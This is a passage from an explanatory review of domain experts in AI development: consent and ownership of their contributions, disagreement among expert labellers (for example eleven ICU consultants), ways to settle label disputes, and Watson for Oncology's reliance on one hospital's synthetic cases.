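Mathematicians could settle a disputed problem by working through the solution, but there is no such check for a neutrality standard, so a mistaken rule could go uncorrected for much longer. The closest substitute is to have a different panel repeat the work. Goldfarb and colleagues consider this a priority because they do not know whether equally qualified experts would have produced substantially different labels for training the judge.

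## How a development team works with little expert time

Forum AI could call on its experts for interviews, labelling and settling disagreements, but many teams get far less of their experts' time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* follows one such team at a private American university that was building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The domain experts were affiliated with the university's teaching centre, whose consultants give this kind of advice in person.

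Annalisa Szymanski, the paper's first author, joined the team for 12 weeks in summer 2025 and recorded 70.8 hours of observations. Towards the end, the researchers interviewed the three developers, the education scholar who set the project's goals, and at least five of the experts. As a member of the team, Szymanski saw informal decisions that rarely appear in published papers, but she was also describing her own colleagues.

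### From real consultations to synthetic ones

The team first wanted recordings of real consultations to train the model and to compare with its answers. But recording required the lecturers' consent and might have made them less open or put them off coming. The centre saw no direct benefit in it, and the project manager decided not to insist. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which describes a framework for AI agents that learn by observing professionals, requires developers to settle the rights of everyone they observe before they start.

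Next, the developers recorded a few staged consultations, but the transcripts were full of filler words and took too long to clean. They then built a simulator in which a chatbot played a lecturer with a teaching problem and an expert typed advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced more than 130 dialogues, or about seven each.

The experts decided what advice to give and could look for problems that interested them. The developers controlled which problems the simulator raised, and they checked its questions with an automated judge whose criteria a team member had written. The problems became repetitive, and one expert could manage only two or three dialogues at a time. The problems may also have left out important parts of the job. Another expert explained that lecturers sometimes come to the centre feeling vulnerable and worried about their careers. If the simulator never played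 such a lecturer, the data would contain nothing about how to respond to one.

Even 130 dialogues were too few for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The developers therefore generated synthetic dialogues modelled on the real ones, expanding the dataset to 1,000. They had no time to check the synthetic dialogues before training and assessed only the finished model's answers.

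The experts made no decisions at this stage. The developers chose which features of the real dialogues to imitate, and one expert's odd piece of advice could have turned up in several synthetic conversations. Experts could have checked some of these conversations. At five minutes per conversation, reading 100 would have taken a little over eight hours, slightly less than the expert time the team later spent on workshops.

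### Who decided what counted as good advice

The developers used online guides to good practice to draft criteria for an automated judge that would score the chatbot. They found these criteria too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts edited the criteria, compared the judge's scores with their own opinions and tried out the chatbot.

In these workshops, the experts could clarify what a criterion meant, change its rating scale or suggest a new one. But they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether an edit had changed its scores, so they made only minor changes even where they disagreed with it. Some also lost track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. Experts asked to see the draft in advance and to be able to test edits during the session, and both requests seem reasonable. A deeper limitation was that the workshops started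 from the developers' draft. Each expert had 90 minutes to notice anything missing from a list written by non-experts, whereas Goldfarb and colleagues had begun by interviewing experts.

The team had also planned for experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but this was tedious because the experts had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give both a rating and a reason. The developers took over, believing the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. They may have been right, but the paper reports no measurement of how closely their ratings matched the experts'. The developers then adjusted the automated judge until its rankings came closer to both their own ratings and the experts', so any misunderstanding they had could have carried over to the judge.

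The developers also decided which criteria to rely on. The technical lead explained that a criterion might not be important if most scores on it were perfect, and that the team would then try another that separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This makes sense for comparing two models, but not for deciding whether a chatbot is fit for use. Suppose one criterion was that the chatbot must never tell a lecturer to reveal a student's illness to the class. Both models might score perfectly, but if the team then dropped the criterion, nobody would see the score fall if a later version gave that advice. A teaching consultant would probably want to keep the criterion.

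### Consent, ownership and the power to refuse

The experts joined out of curiosity about AI, for the pay, and because they trusted their university. One wanted to be able to recommend the tool to lecturers and tell them who had made it. Another, a self-described sceptic, was glad to be included. Experts said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. All of them had agreed to take part, so the interviews can't show how many of their colleagues had objections.

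Even a willing participant had doubts about the simulator, saying "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". The developers kept to the approved uses of the data, but consent means less when people don't understand what they are agreeing to, and some experts found the idea of an automated judge hard to follow. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that specify whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment. They also suggest agreements that limit where contributions can be used, for example to one organisation. Because hourly pay ends while the system continues to use the advice, they suggest rewards such as authorship or shared rights.

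Withdrawing consent later would be difficult. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that a contribution becomes harder to trace and remove each time a system transforms it. If one of the InstructAI experts withdrew consent, the developers could easily delete the original dialogue, but to remove the synthetic dialogues based on it, they would need a record of which ones those were. After fine-tuning, the advice would survive only as small changes spread across the model's weights, and removing it reliably would probably mean retraining the model without it.

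Ekelhart and colleagues therefore propose recording who supplied each item, and for what purpose, when it enters the system. It would also help if a small team told experts when fine-tuning begins, because withdrawing a dialogue is harder after that.

People may also be less willing to share expertise with a machine than with colleagues. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources to complete a simulated work task, then asked whether an organisation could reuse the material from it. Thirty of 31 participants agreed to reuse by other professionals, compared with 23 of 30 for reuse by AI systems. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to about six people, so its true size is uncertain. The task also took only about an hour, and people might be more protective of methods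 they had developed over a career.

Participants in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise, rating this 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.10 in the other group. Credit and the ability to correct or withdraw a contribution would also have made them more willing to share, to a greater extent than in the other group. But some participants preferred to stay anonymous, so naming every contributor could discourage some experts from sharing.

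*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a preliminary paper, reports a large survey experiment in which American workers held back expertise once they knew it could train AI. In the paper's economic model, letting each worker own their data ends the withholding, but each worker's data strengthens the employer's bargaining position against the others, and all of them may end up worse off. Collective ownership gives the best outcome in the model. This bargaining problem could also arise at a teaching centre, where one consultant who refuses to contribute gains little protection if 17 colleagues agree.

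Refusing to contribute is also different from blocking a release. The centre's reluctance stopped the recordings, but oversight as Kowald and colleagues define it includes the ability to stop the system itself. The study ended before deployment and describes no point at which an expert could have blocked the chatbot, though the scholar who set the project's goals may have had enough influence to do so. Szymanski and colleagues recommend regular expert reviews, which would let experts stop a system only if a bad review could delay the release.

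### What experts do in published research

The InstructAI experts did more varied work than most experts in published papers. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on building machine-learning systems, found by searching titles for terms such as "domain expert" and "non-expert". They recorded how each paper defined expertise, when experts took part and what they did. They divided the papers, both coded 10%, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed on the categories. They could count one paper under several expert roles.

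| What experts did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Supplied data, such as labels or examples | 52 |
| Explained a process or checked facts | 32 |
| Used the system or took part in user tests | 29 |
| Advised on the problem | 18 |
| Helped decide what the system should do or how it should work | 4 |

Supplying data was the experts' most common role, with 52 instances, though these were not a majority of the total. In 37 of them, experts directly provided material such as labels. In the other 15, developers recorded the experts, for example by tracking their eye movements, or collected material the experts had already published. Experts helped formulate the problem, which includes deciding what the system should predict, in only four instances. They took part in more than one phase of development in just 18 papers.

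In 51 papers, the researchers never explained what made someone an expert, and in 29, Díaz and Smith could not even infer a definition. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. They may have been suitable for the task, but a reader who saw only the word "expert" might assume much more experience and trust the results accordingly.

When researchers gave a basis for expertise, it was usually education or a profession. They rarely sought out people without formal credentials, who can know things that qualified people don't. Díaz and Smith cite a project in which social-work graduate students and members of the local community labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members recognised details about gangs that the students missed, even though they had helped to train the students. It is unclear whether the community members' labels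 improved the model. Students would be an obvious source of such knowledge for a teaching chatbot, but Szymanski and colleagues mention no role for them.

These counts depend on what researchers chose to report. Some experts may have had more influence than the papers describe, and the search missed projects whose titles lacked the search terms. Díaz and Smith treat their results as a snapshot, so the proportions may not hold for machine learning as a whole.

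### Two specialists' rules in one agent

A company with very few experts may try to write down their knowledge so that others can use it without asking them. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Siemens. The company's simulation software helps engineers search for the best design of a product such as a car battery, but the engineers often need a specialist's help to plot the results clearly.

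The researchers interviewed a specialist in the software and a specialist in data visualisation for 60 to 90 minutes each. They turned the clear rules from these interviews into Python code. For example, engineers should check whether the search has converged, meaning that its results have settled, before analysing anything. The researchers put design advice, such as using solid lines for converged results and dashed lines for others, into the language model's written instructions. When the early plots were poor, they obtained more visualisation rules.

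Twelve evaluators then rated, from 0 to 3, plots made in five scenarios by the agent and by a language model that could look up relevant documents but did not have the experts' rules. The agent averaged 2.60 and the other system 0.85, which Ulan uulu and colleagues report as a 206% improvement. The gain ranged from 0.83 points in one scenario to 2.58 in the one about electric motors, where the system without rules plotted 14 quantities on a scale so large that the graph was a flat line, while the agent chose two related quantities. In a separate comparison, the agent correctly applied the dashed-line rule, while a human engineer had used solid lines for everything.

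The evaluators compared the agent with a weaker program, not with an expert, so their ratings do not establish the paper's conclusion that non-experts can now produce expert-level plots. When the paper does compare the agent's plots with an expert's, one gives less insight into which designs to choose, and in another the agent missed an outlier that the expert had highlighted. A visualisation specialist at the company judged these plots. The paper does not make clear whether the same person had supplied the rules, in which case the judgement was not independent.

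Ulan uulu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on two experts from one organisation may have introduced selection bias. They defend the choice by saying that the project needed two kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. But because the experts knew different things, neither was well placed to check the other, and one expert's unusual preference could reach every user. One hospital's preferences spread in a similar way through Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments.

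### Sharing knowledge without losing the expert

When specialists are scarce, codifying their expertise can give a junior engineer a useful plot immediately and leave the specialist more time for difficult problems. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, in which an assistant learned from the conversations of the most successful workers. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most.

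The same process can also remove experts from later decisions. The Siemens framework is designed to reach expert-level quality "without requiring expert oversight". But a short interview is unlikely to cover every exception to a rule. *The Digital Apprentice* points out that many different ways of thinking could explain the same decisions, so observing the expert at work doesn't fully solve this. The agent's main users struggle to make good plots, so they may not notice when a rule doesn't fit their data. If the specialist leaves, the company loses the person most likely to know when to change the rules.

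Experts can more easily keep control of rules that people can read. A Siemens specialist could find the rule about convergence, correct it and see the effect on the next plot. An InstructAI expert has no comparable way to edit advice that the model learned during fine-tuning. But the specialist still needs the authority to change the rule, paid time to review it, and a way to learn how others are using it. One participant in Song and colleagues' experiment wanted a notification whenever someone used or viewed a contribution, so that they could correct outdated information.

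## Eleven intensive-care consultants and the models built from their labels

The two Siemens specialists knew different things, so their project could not show how much the agent would have changed if somebody else had supplied the rules. An earlier experiment in intensive care came closer to measuring this. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used labels from 11 consultants at one hospital, who had all labelled the same patient data, and trained a separate model on each consultant's labels. The models' predictions for new patients differed widely.

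### Sixty records, labelled eleven times

The data were 60 hourly records from the intensive care unit of the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow, chosen at random from 80,291. Each record had six numbers that clinicians regularly use to judge how ill a patient is: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the proportion of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing, the oxygen level in the blood, the average blood pressure and the heart rate. The consultants labelled each record on a five-point scale, from A for a relatively stable patient to E for severe cardiovascular instability.

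The consultants' labels differed widely. Consultant 2 labelled six records E and two C, while consultant 8 labelled one E and 22 C.

For each consultant, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines the answers of many decision trees. Three other types of model gave similar results, so the disagreement was not specific to random forests. The consultants' models also relied on different variables. The dose of noradrenaline mattered most in deciding whether a patient was an A in consultant 4's model, while oxygen supply mattered most in consultant 2's.

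The test patients came from HiRID, a public database of about 33,000 intensive care admissions in Bern, Switzerland. The researchers had also considered a database from Boston, but the Bern patients were a closer match in severity to the Glasgow patients. Adrenaline or noradrenaline was involved in 31.5% of admissions in Bern and 40% of the Glasgow records, but only 5.9% of admissions in Boston. The test used 1,300 records from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and 1,300 from the last hour before a patient died. A model was right if it gave a record in the first group an A or a record in the second an E.

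### What the disagreement means for a patient

| Data | Fleiss' kappa, all 11 models | Average Cohen's kappa between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow records (internal validation) | 0.383 | – |
| All Bern records | 0.236 | 0.255 |
| Bern patients discharged alive | 0.174 | 0.21 |
| Bern patients who died | 0.267 | 0.28 |

All these values are low. Among individual pairs of models in Bern, kappa ranged from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.48. If two models each classified half of all patients as ready to leave intensive care, a kappa of 0.21 would mean that their classifications differed for almost 40% of patients. Whether a patient moved to an ordinary ward could depend on which consultant had labelled 60 records in Glasgow. Consultant 10's model was the least likely to recommend discharge, and those of consultants 2 and 4 were the most likely.

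Agreement was somewhat better for patients who died, but the models were not good at recognising them. Consultant 8's model gave an E to only 1.5% of the Bern records, so it could have identified at most 39 of the 1,300 deaths. Consultant 2's model gave an E to 11.2%, so it could have identified at most 291. Sylolypavan and colleagues warn against reading much into the results for deaths, because the Glasgow labels included so few Es.

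These figures describe the models, and the consultants themselves might have agreed more about the Bern patients. Some of the disagreement may have come from the small dataset, because a model trained on 60 records can easily pick up accidental patterns. The study did not measure how much two models would differ if they were trained on different sets of 60 records labelled by the same consultant.

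The test was also artificial, since consultants normally look at how a patient has changed over several hours. The researchers ran a second test with five hourly readings for each of 1,064 patients. Under the same strict scoring, Fleiss' kappa was 0.211 for discharges and 0.326 for deaths. When they let a wider range of severity scores count as predicting discharge or death, it rose to 0.579 for deaths but only 0.294 for discharges, so the models still disagreed about who was ready to leave.

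### Why experts disagree with each other and with themselves

Sylolypavan and colleagues list four causes of inconsistent labels: too little information, too little expertise, slips, and subjectivity, which covers both bias and differences in judgement. They attribute most of the disagreement in Glasgow to bias, judgement and random variation, because the consultants were highly experienced and understood the task. Missing information could also have contributed, because six numbers don't show why a patient is in intensive care, and two consultants who imagined different histories could reasonably have chosen different labels.

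Differences in judgement are not necessarily mistakes. Models could reproduce the labels of consultants 2 and 8 fairly well, so both consultants seem to have followed consistent but different rules. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may be clinically useful.

A single memorable case can bias a doctor's decisions. In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. If that doctor labelled the training data and the data included occupations, a model could learn the same bias.

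Experts can also apply the same written scale in different ways. *Real-world inter-observer variability of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score* (Pérez-Torres, Merino-García and colleagues, 2023), a letter about a standard score for organ failure, reports that some intensive care doctors follow the original definition strictly, while others adapt it to newer treatments. Clearer instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. In *TaPaD*, a project to label damage to tactile paving, average agreement (kappa) between the main annotator and four others rose from 0.39 to 0.90 after the researchers clarified the guidelines. The 0.90 figure is not independent confirmation, though, because the four had just had the right answers explained to them.

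A single expert also changes their mind. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey that asked surgeons about the same cases at different times. In 12 of the 19 test cases, the surgeons reversed at least 20% of their answers. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a finding that pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time for breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality. Borgohain and Mariathas could not check for such changes in HealthBench because no physician had graded the same case twice. If a developer collects each label only once, nobody can tell which labels the expert would later change.

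### Looking for a super expert

When experts disagree, a team might defer to the most senior one. Sylolypavan and colleagues looked for such a "super expert" among the Glasgow consultants. Because the data were anonymous and did not record seniority, they compared how well each model reproduced its own consultant's labels with how well it predicted outcomes in Bern. They reasoned that if some consultants were better, their models should do well on both. The correlation between the two was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the idea of a super expert.

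This is not strong evidence against super experts. A consultant whose labels are easy to reproduce need not be senior or skilled. With only 11 consultants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.85. The study found no consultant who clearly should settle the others' disagreements, but it could easily have missed one.

### When all the votes do worse than some of them

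The other common solution is a majority vote. A model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants scored only 0.254 in Bern. A model trained on the majority label of just the consultants whose labels were most "learnable" scored 0.438, better than almost all the individual models.

Learnability measures how well a program can reproduce a consultant's labels. The researchers split the 60 records into five parts, trained a model on four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. Only consultants who scored above 0.7 had a vote, apparently consultants 2, 4 and 8.

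The scores are a form of F1 that normally equals the share of correct answers when each patient gets one label. By that measure, the model built from the vote of all 11 consultants labelled roughly 660 of the 2,600 records correctly, and the model built from the selective vote labelled about 1,140 correctly. But half of the test patients had left intensive care alive, so a program that labelled every patient A would have scored 0.50. The selective vote improved on a very poor model, and Sylolypavan and colleagues accept that most of their models performed badly.

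Learnability probably does not select for accuracy, because it favours simple, consistent rules whether or not they are right. A consultant who labelled every patient C would be perfectly learnable but useless. Another might weigh all six numbers together skilfully and still appear inconsistent, because 60 records are too few for a program to work out a subtle rule.

The selective vote may also have done better because of how the test worked. Only A and E could be correct, and a vote among 11 people tends to produce labels in the middle. If four consultants chose A, five chose B and two chose C, the majority label would be B, which the test always counted as wrong. Consultants 2 and 4, whose models were the most likely to recommend discharge, were two of the three consultants in the selected group. Their votes would probably have produced more As, which would help because half of the correct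 answers were A. In the five-hour test with more generous scoring, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full vote, which fits this explanation. In that test, the more learnable consultants tended to have worse models, with a correlation of −0.51.

Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest two further checks, one for consistency and one for accuracy. A developer can hide repeated records in the data to see whether an expert labels them the same way twice. A panel can also prepare cases with agreed answers and exclude any expert whose model gets too many of them wrong.

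### One expert cannot both label and grade

The same person should not supply both the training labels and the test answers, however good an expert they are. Suppose an expert judges whether 100 patients have a disease and is wrong about 10 of them. A model that copies the expert perfectly is also wrong about those 10, but it scores 100 because all its answers match the expert's. A model that is right about every patient scores only 90, so a developer who trusted the scores would keep the worse model.

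A second expert can correct this, but only if their mistakes are different. Suppose the second expert also gets 10 patients wrong:

| | Patients right | Score from first expert | Score from second expert, no shared mistakes | Score from second expert, same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first expert | 90 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Perfect model | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the experts make no mistakes in common, the copy loses points for both experts' mistakes and the perfect model scores higher, even though the second expert is no more accurate than the first. If they share more than five of their 10 mistakes, the copy again scores higher. The second expert should therefore have trained or worked elsewhere if possible, because colleagues may share their hospital's view of the right answer.

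Real models rarely copy the experts who labelled their training data perfectly. *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy* tested a model for eye disease on 200 scans that two groups of graders had assessed. The model's agreement (kappa) was 0.57 with the group that had supplied its training labels and 0.56 with the other group. This model seems to have learned little that was specific to the first group.

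Testing a model against one person's labels can also make it look worse than it is. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) scored a language model on 100 reports that two people had labelled. The model generally did better against the labels they had agreed on than against one person's labels chosen at random, presumably because the agreed labels contained fewer individual mistakes.

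### Repeat labelling and second readers

The easiest check is to have the same expert label some of the data again. For *CLARISA*, a program that classifies where a protein appears in tissue, one expert relabelled 180 image regions after 12 months without seeing their original labels. The new labels matched the originals in 154 cases, a kappa of 0.703. A second expert matched the originals in 150 cases, a kappa of 0.651. The first expert matched their own earlier labels only slightly more often than the second expert did, so much of the disagreement between two experts may come from each one's own inconsistency.

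Repeat labelling needs no new specialist and takes only a few hours, although the team must wait long enough for the expert to forget the cases. It cannot reveal an error that the expert makes every time, so the doctor who sends every farmer for an angiogram would pass.

A second reader can catch such habits, but it matters whether they see the first reader's answers. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, pairs of physicians independently looked for errors in 1,000 chains of reasoning. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.691. For the published labels, however, one physician made the initial judgement and another checked it. Checking takes less work than labelling from scratch and can correct obvious mistakes, but a checker may also accept a doubtful answer because it is already there. The agreement figures come from the independent labels, so they don't directly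 measure how reliable the checked ones are.

Specialists' time is the main resource that labelling uses. In *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care* (Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), seven clinicians each marked when five patients were coming off mechanical ventilation, in a workshop of about 45 minutes. At that pace, 1,000 admissions would take one clinician 150 hours, and three independent readers would need 450 hours in total. New readers can be slower. The main annotator of *TaPaD* finished a set of 20 images in 17.5 minutes, while the four others took 55 minutes on average.

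### Settling disagreements

Once several experts have labelled the same data, settling their disagreements can take much less work than the labelling did. In *Explainability of a Deep Learning Model for Mediastinal Lymph Node Station Classification*, three experts each labelled 3,131 ultrasound images, giving 9,393 labels. All three agreed on 81.6% of the images and two of the three on another 15.1%, which left only 103 images for a meeting.

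Majority votes work well when experts make unrelated mistakes. If three experts each misjudged 10% of yes-or-no cases independently, their majority vote would be wrong in only 2.8%. Shared mistakes reduce this benefit, and so does an unsuitable panel. *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage* had a colorectal surgeon, a surgical resident and a medical graduate student rate the images. All three agreed on only 47.2% of them, and nearly all the rest were settled by a majority vote, in which the two less experienced raters could overrule the surgeon.

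Discussion can reduce disagreement without ending it. After the glaucoma specialists in *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis* held a consensus meeting, their rate of disagreement about optic nerve damage fell from 39% to 23%. A majority vote decided the images that remained ambiguous.

A team may instead ask a senior colleague to adjudicate, as Forum AI did for its news standards. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this does not make the answer certain. If two doctors disagree and a third decides, a different third doctor might have decided the other way, so the adjudicator's label is one more opinion. An adjudicator with better information, such as a later scan, would be a stronger authority than one who only has more experience.

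### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A vote or an adjudicator produces one label per case, with no record of how close the decision was. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes an alternative, soft labelling, which records a probability for each possible answer. If two of three experts think a patient's movement is impaired, the model's training target is about 0.67 instead of a definite yes. *Objective Assessment of Ideomotor Limb Apraxia Using Markerless Computer Vision*, a proposal for a system to assess movement disorders, plans to use soft labels from at least three raters and treats their agreement as a realistic ceiling for the system's performance.

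Elangovan and colleagues show why the disagreement is also worth keeping in a test. Suppose the correct answer for each case is the majority opinion of a large group of doctors, and 60% of them support it. Another doctor with similar training would give that answer about 60% of the time, and would have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 such cases. With 90% support, the chance would be 99%. A low score may therefore reflect disagreement about the answers rather than the doctor's lack of skill.

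Elangovan and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays whose reference labels came from five radiologists. Three other radiologists and several AI models then looked for medical devices in the images. When the first five had agreed unanimously, the three radiologists achieved an F1 of 0.98, and both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 22 points behind. When the five had split three to two, the three radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at around 0.76. A test full of disputed images would have made the models look as good as the radiologists or slightly better. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, which is impossible with only one label per case.

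The drawback is the number of experts needed. With three raters, one dissenting vote could mean that the case is ambiguous or that the rater pressed the wrong button. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 in one dataset and from 40 to 100 in another. Few hospitals could find 20 specialists for one project. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) also describes having several experts label every new case as often infeasible, and instead trains a model to predict how they would disagree. That saves time later, but the model still has to learn from cases that several experts have labelled.

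### Checking labels against what happened later

All of these methods compare opinions with other opinions. Later outcomes can show that every expert was wrong, which is why the Bern data were valuable. The Glasgow researchers could not check the consultants' original labels against outcomes, because they could not trace patients from the anonymised records. A team that wants to use outcomes has to plan to track them before collecting the labels, and may have to wait months or years for them.

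Outcomes also need careful interpretation. A patient whom a consultant rightly labels E may survive because the staff treated the emergency. Discharge is a doctor's decision and can depend on whether another ward has a free bed. If the outcome is partly another doctor's opinion, a model can predict it well by learning that hospital's usual practice, without assessing more accurately how ill patients are.

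### When one expert is enough

Collecting more ratings per case is not always the best use of a limited budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found nearly the opposite for comparisons between two models, where up to 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results. The best balance between cases and ratings per case depends on the task and the measure, but adding cases does not correct an expert's habitual mistakes.

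One expert can be enough when a check other than a second opinion will expose a serious mistake, as CLASS-PT did for Nguyen. Relying on one expert is also reasonable when a second has independently labelled a representative sample and the disagreements were few and minor. If the aim is to follow one person's preferences, as in a program that sorts a doctor's own reading list, nobody else's labels would be more correct.

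A single expert's labels are hard to defend when no one has checked whether that expert would give the same labels again. *Deep Learning-Based Evaluation of Maxillary Dental Midline Deviation on Orthodontic Frontal Photographs* acknowledges that one person labelled all its images and that this person's consistency was never tested. It calls this a substantive limitation because its whole analysis depends on those labels.

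A team with little expert time can have one expert label the training data and several others label the test data. Suppose it has 2,000 training images and 300 test images. If one expert labelled the training images and three others each labelled the test images, they would make 2,900 judgements, compared with 6,900 if three experts labelled everything. The model could still learn the first expert's habits, but the test would have a good chance of exposing them, provided the other three did not share them.

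## Watson for Oncology and the judgement of one hospital

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In 2012, IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose doctors would train a version of Watson to recommend cancer treatments. IBM began selling this version, Watson for Oncology, about three years later. The two dozen or so experts who took part were among the best in the world, but they all worked at the same hospital.

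### What the doctors supplied

A user entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into three groups: recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red). *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that these recommendations came only from the hospital's doctors. The doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment to prefer. Watson searched the literature separately and displayed relevant studies, which made the advice look like a summary of the world's research.

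Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, noticed the effect of this separation. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, but supported the advice with a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

STAT's reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer, where five IBM engineers sat across from three oncologists, one each for surgery, radiation and drugs. The doctors had to choose a treatment for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon noted that removing the bladder rarely cured such patients, and the radiation specialist objected that they had no trial to justify a green label, but they had to go ahead anyway. A doctor abroad could not tell from the colour whether a recommendation was based on a large trial or on the experience of the doctors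 at the session.

Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that vast experience is the next best thing to a trial, and that doctors who rarely see an unusual cancer should be able to benefit from that experience. This defence is reasonable where no better evidence exists, provided the doctors using Watson know whose experience they are relying on.

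### Why IBM used invented patients

*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, 2018) describes slides that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy chief health officer at IBM Watson Health, presented inside the company in June and July 2017. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using synthetic cases in which the hospital's doctors had made up the patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM chose these numbers without a statistician's advice.

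*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports that the breast cancer part of Watson drew on 270 attributes. Just ten yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 1,024 combinations, so with a few hundred examples, Watson would have had to extrapolate for most real patients.

The hospital told STAT that it had first used historical cases, in 2014, until IBM decided that synthetic ones would work better. It said synthetic cases were preferable because old records reflect old standards of care, and because an invented case can include several acceptable treatments instead of only the one a patient received. The first reason is strong. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation. A program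 trained on earlier records would have kept recommending the older treatment.

However, an invented patient has no outcome, so a synthetic case can't show that a treatment failed, as a real record can. It contains only a doctor's opinion of what ought to work. Still, one hospital would have had difficulty learning from outcomes. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, pointed out that even 10,000 lung cancer patients is not many when researchers need to find subgroups that respond differently.

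IBM gave its customers a different impression of the training. In February 2017, its website referred to "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 a senior vice-president claimed that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data". At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one doctor described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Doctors might have questioned Watson's advice more readily if they had known that one or two people had trained it for each cancer.

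### Unsafe recommendations and the replies

Norden's slides referred to "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

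Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this recommendation came from system testing and had reached no real patient. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents. Testing is meant to find such errors, so the reply is fair, but it covers only one of the examples, and IBM was already selling the product. This error also seems different from the hospital's deliberate preferences. Presumably none of its oncologists would have chosen bevacizumab for this man, and the training had failed to teach Watson when to avoid it. A check against the drug's label could have caught the mistake.

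Other complaints were about the preferences themselves. Some recommendations departed from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines, a standard reference in the United States. Norden suggested adding more cases and having a statistician set the minimum number. Alternatively, IBM could base the advice on standard guidelines, adapt it to each country, and have the hospital identify its own approaches within the system. Doctors abroad could then have seen where the hospital's preferences differed from the usual advice. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either suggestion.

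IBM answered that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year and added national guidelines for cancers ranging from colon to liver. It also rejected the report as neither accurate nor timely and said its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). The slides were a year old by then, so the new releases may have fixed some of the faults. The number of patients shows only how widely hospitals used the products.

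### How often local doctors agreed with Watson

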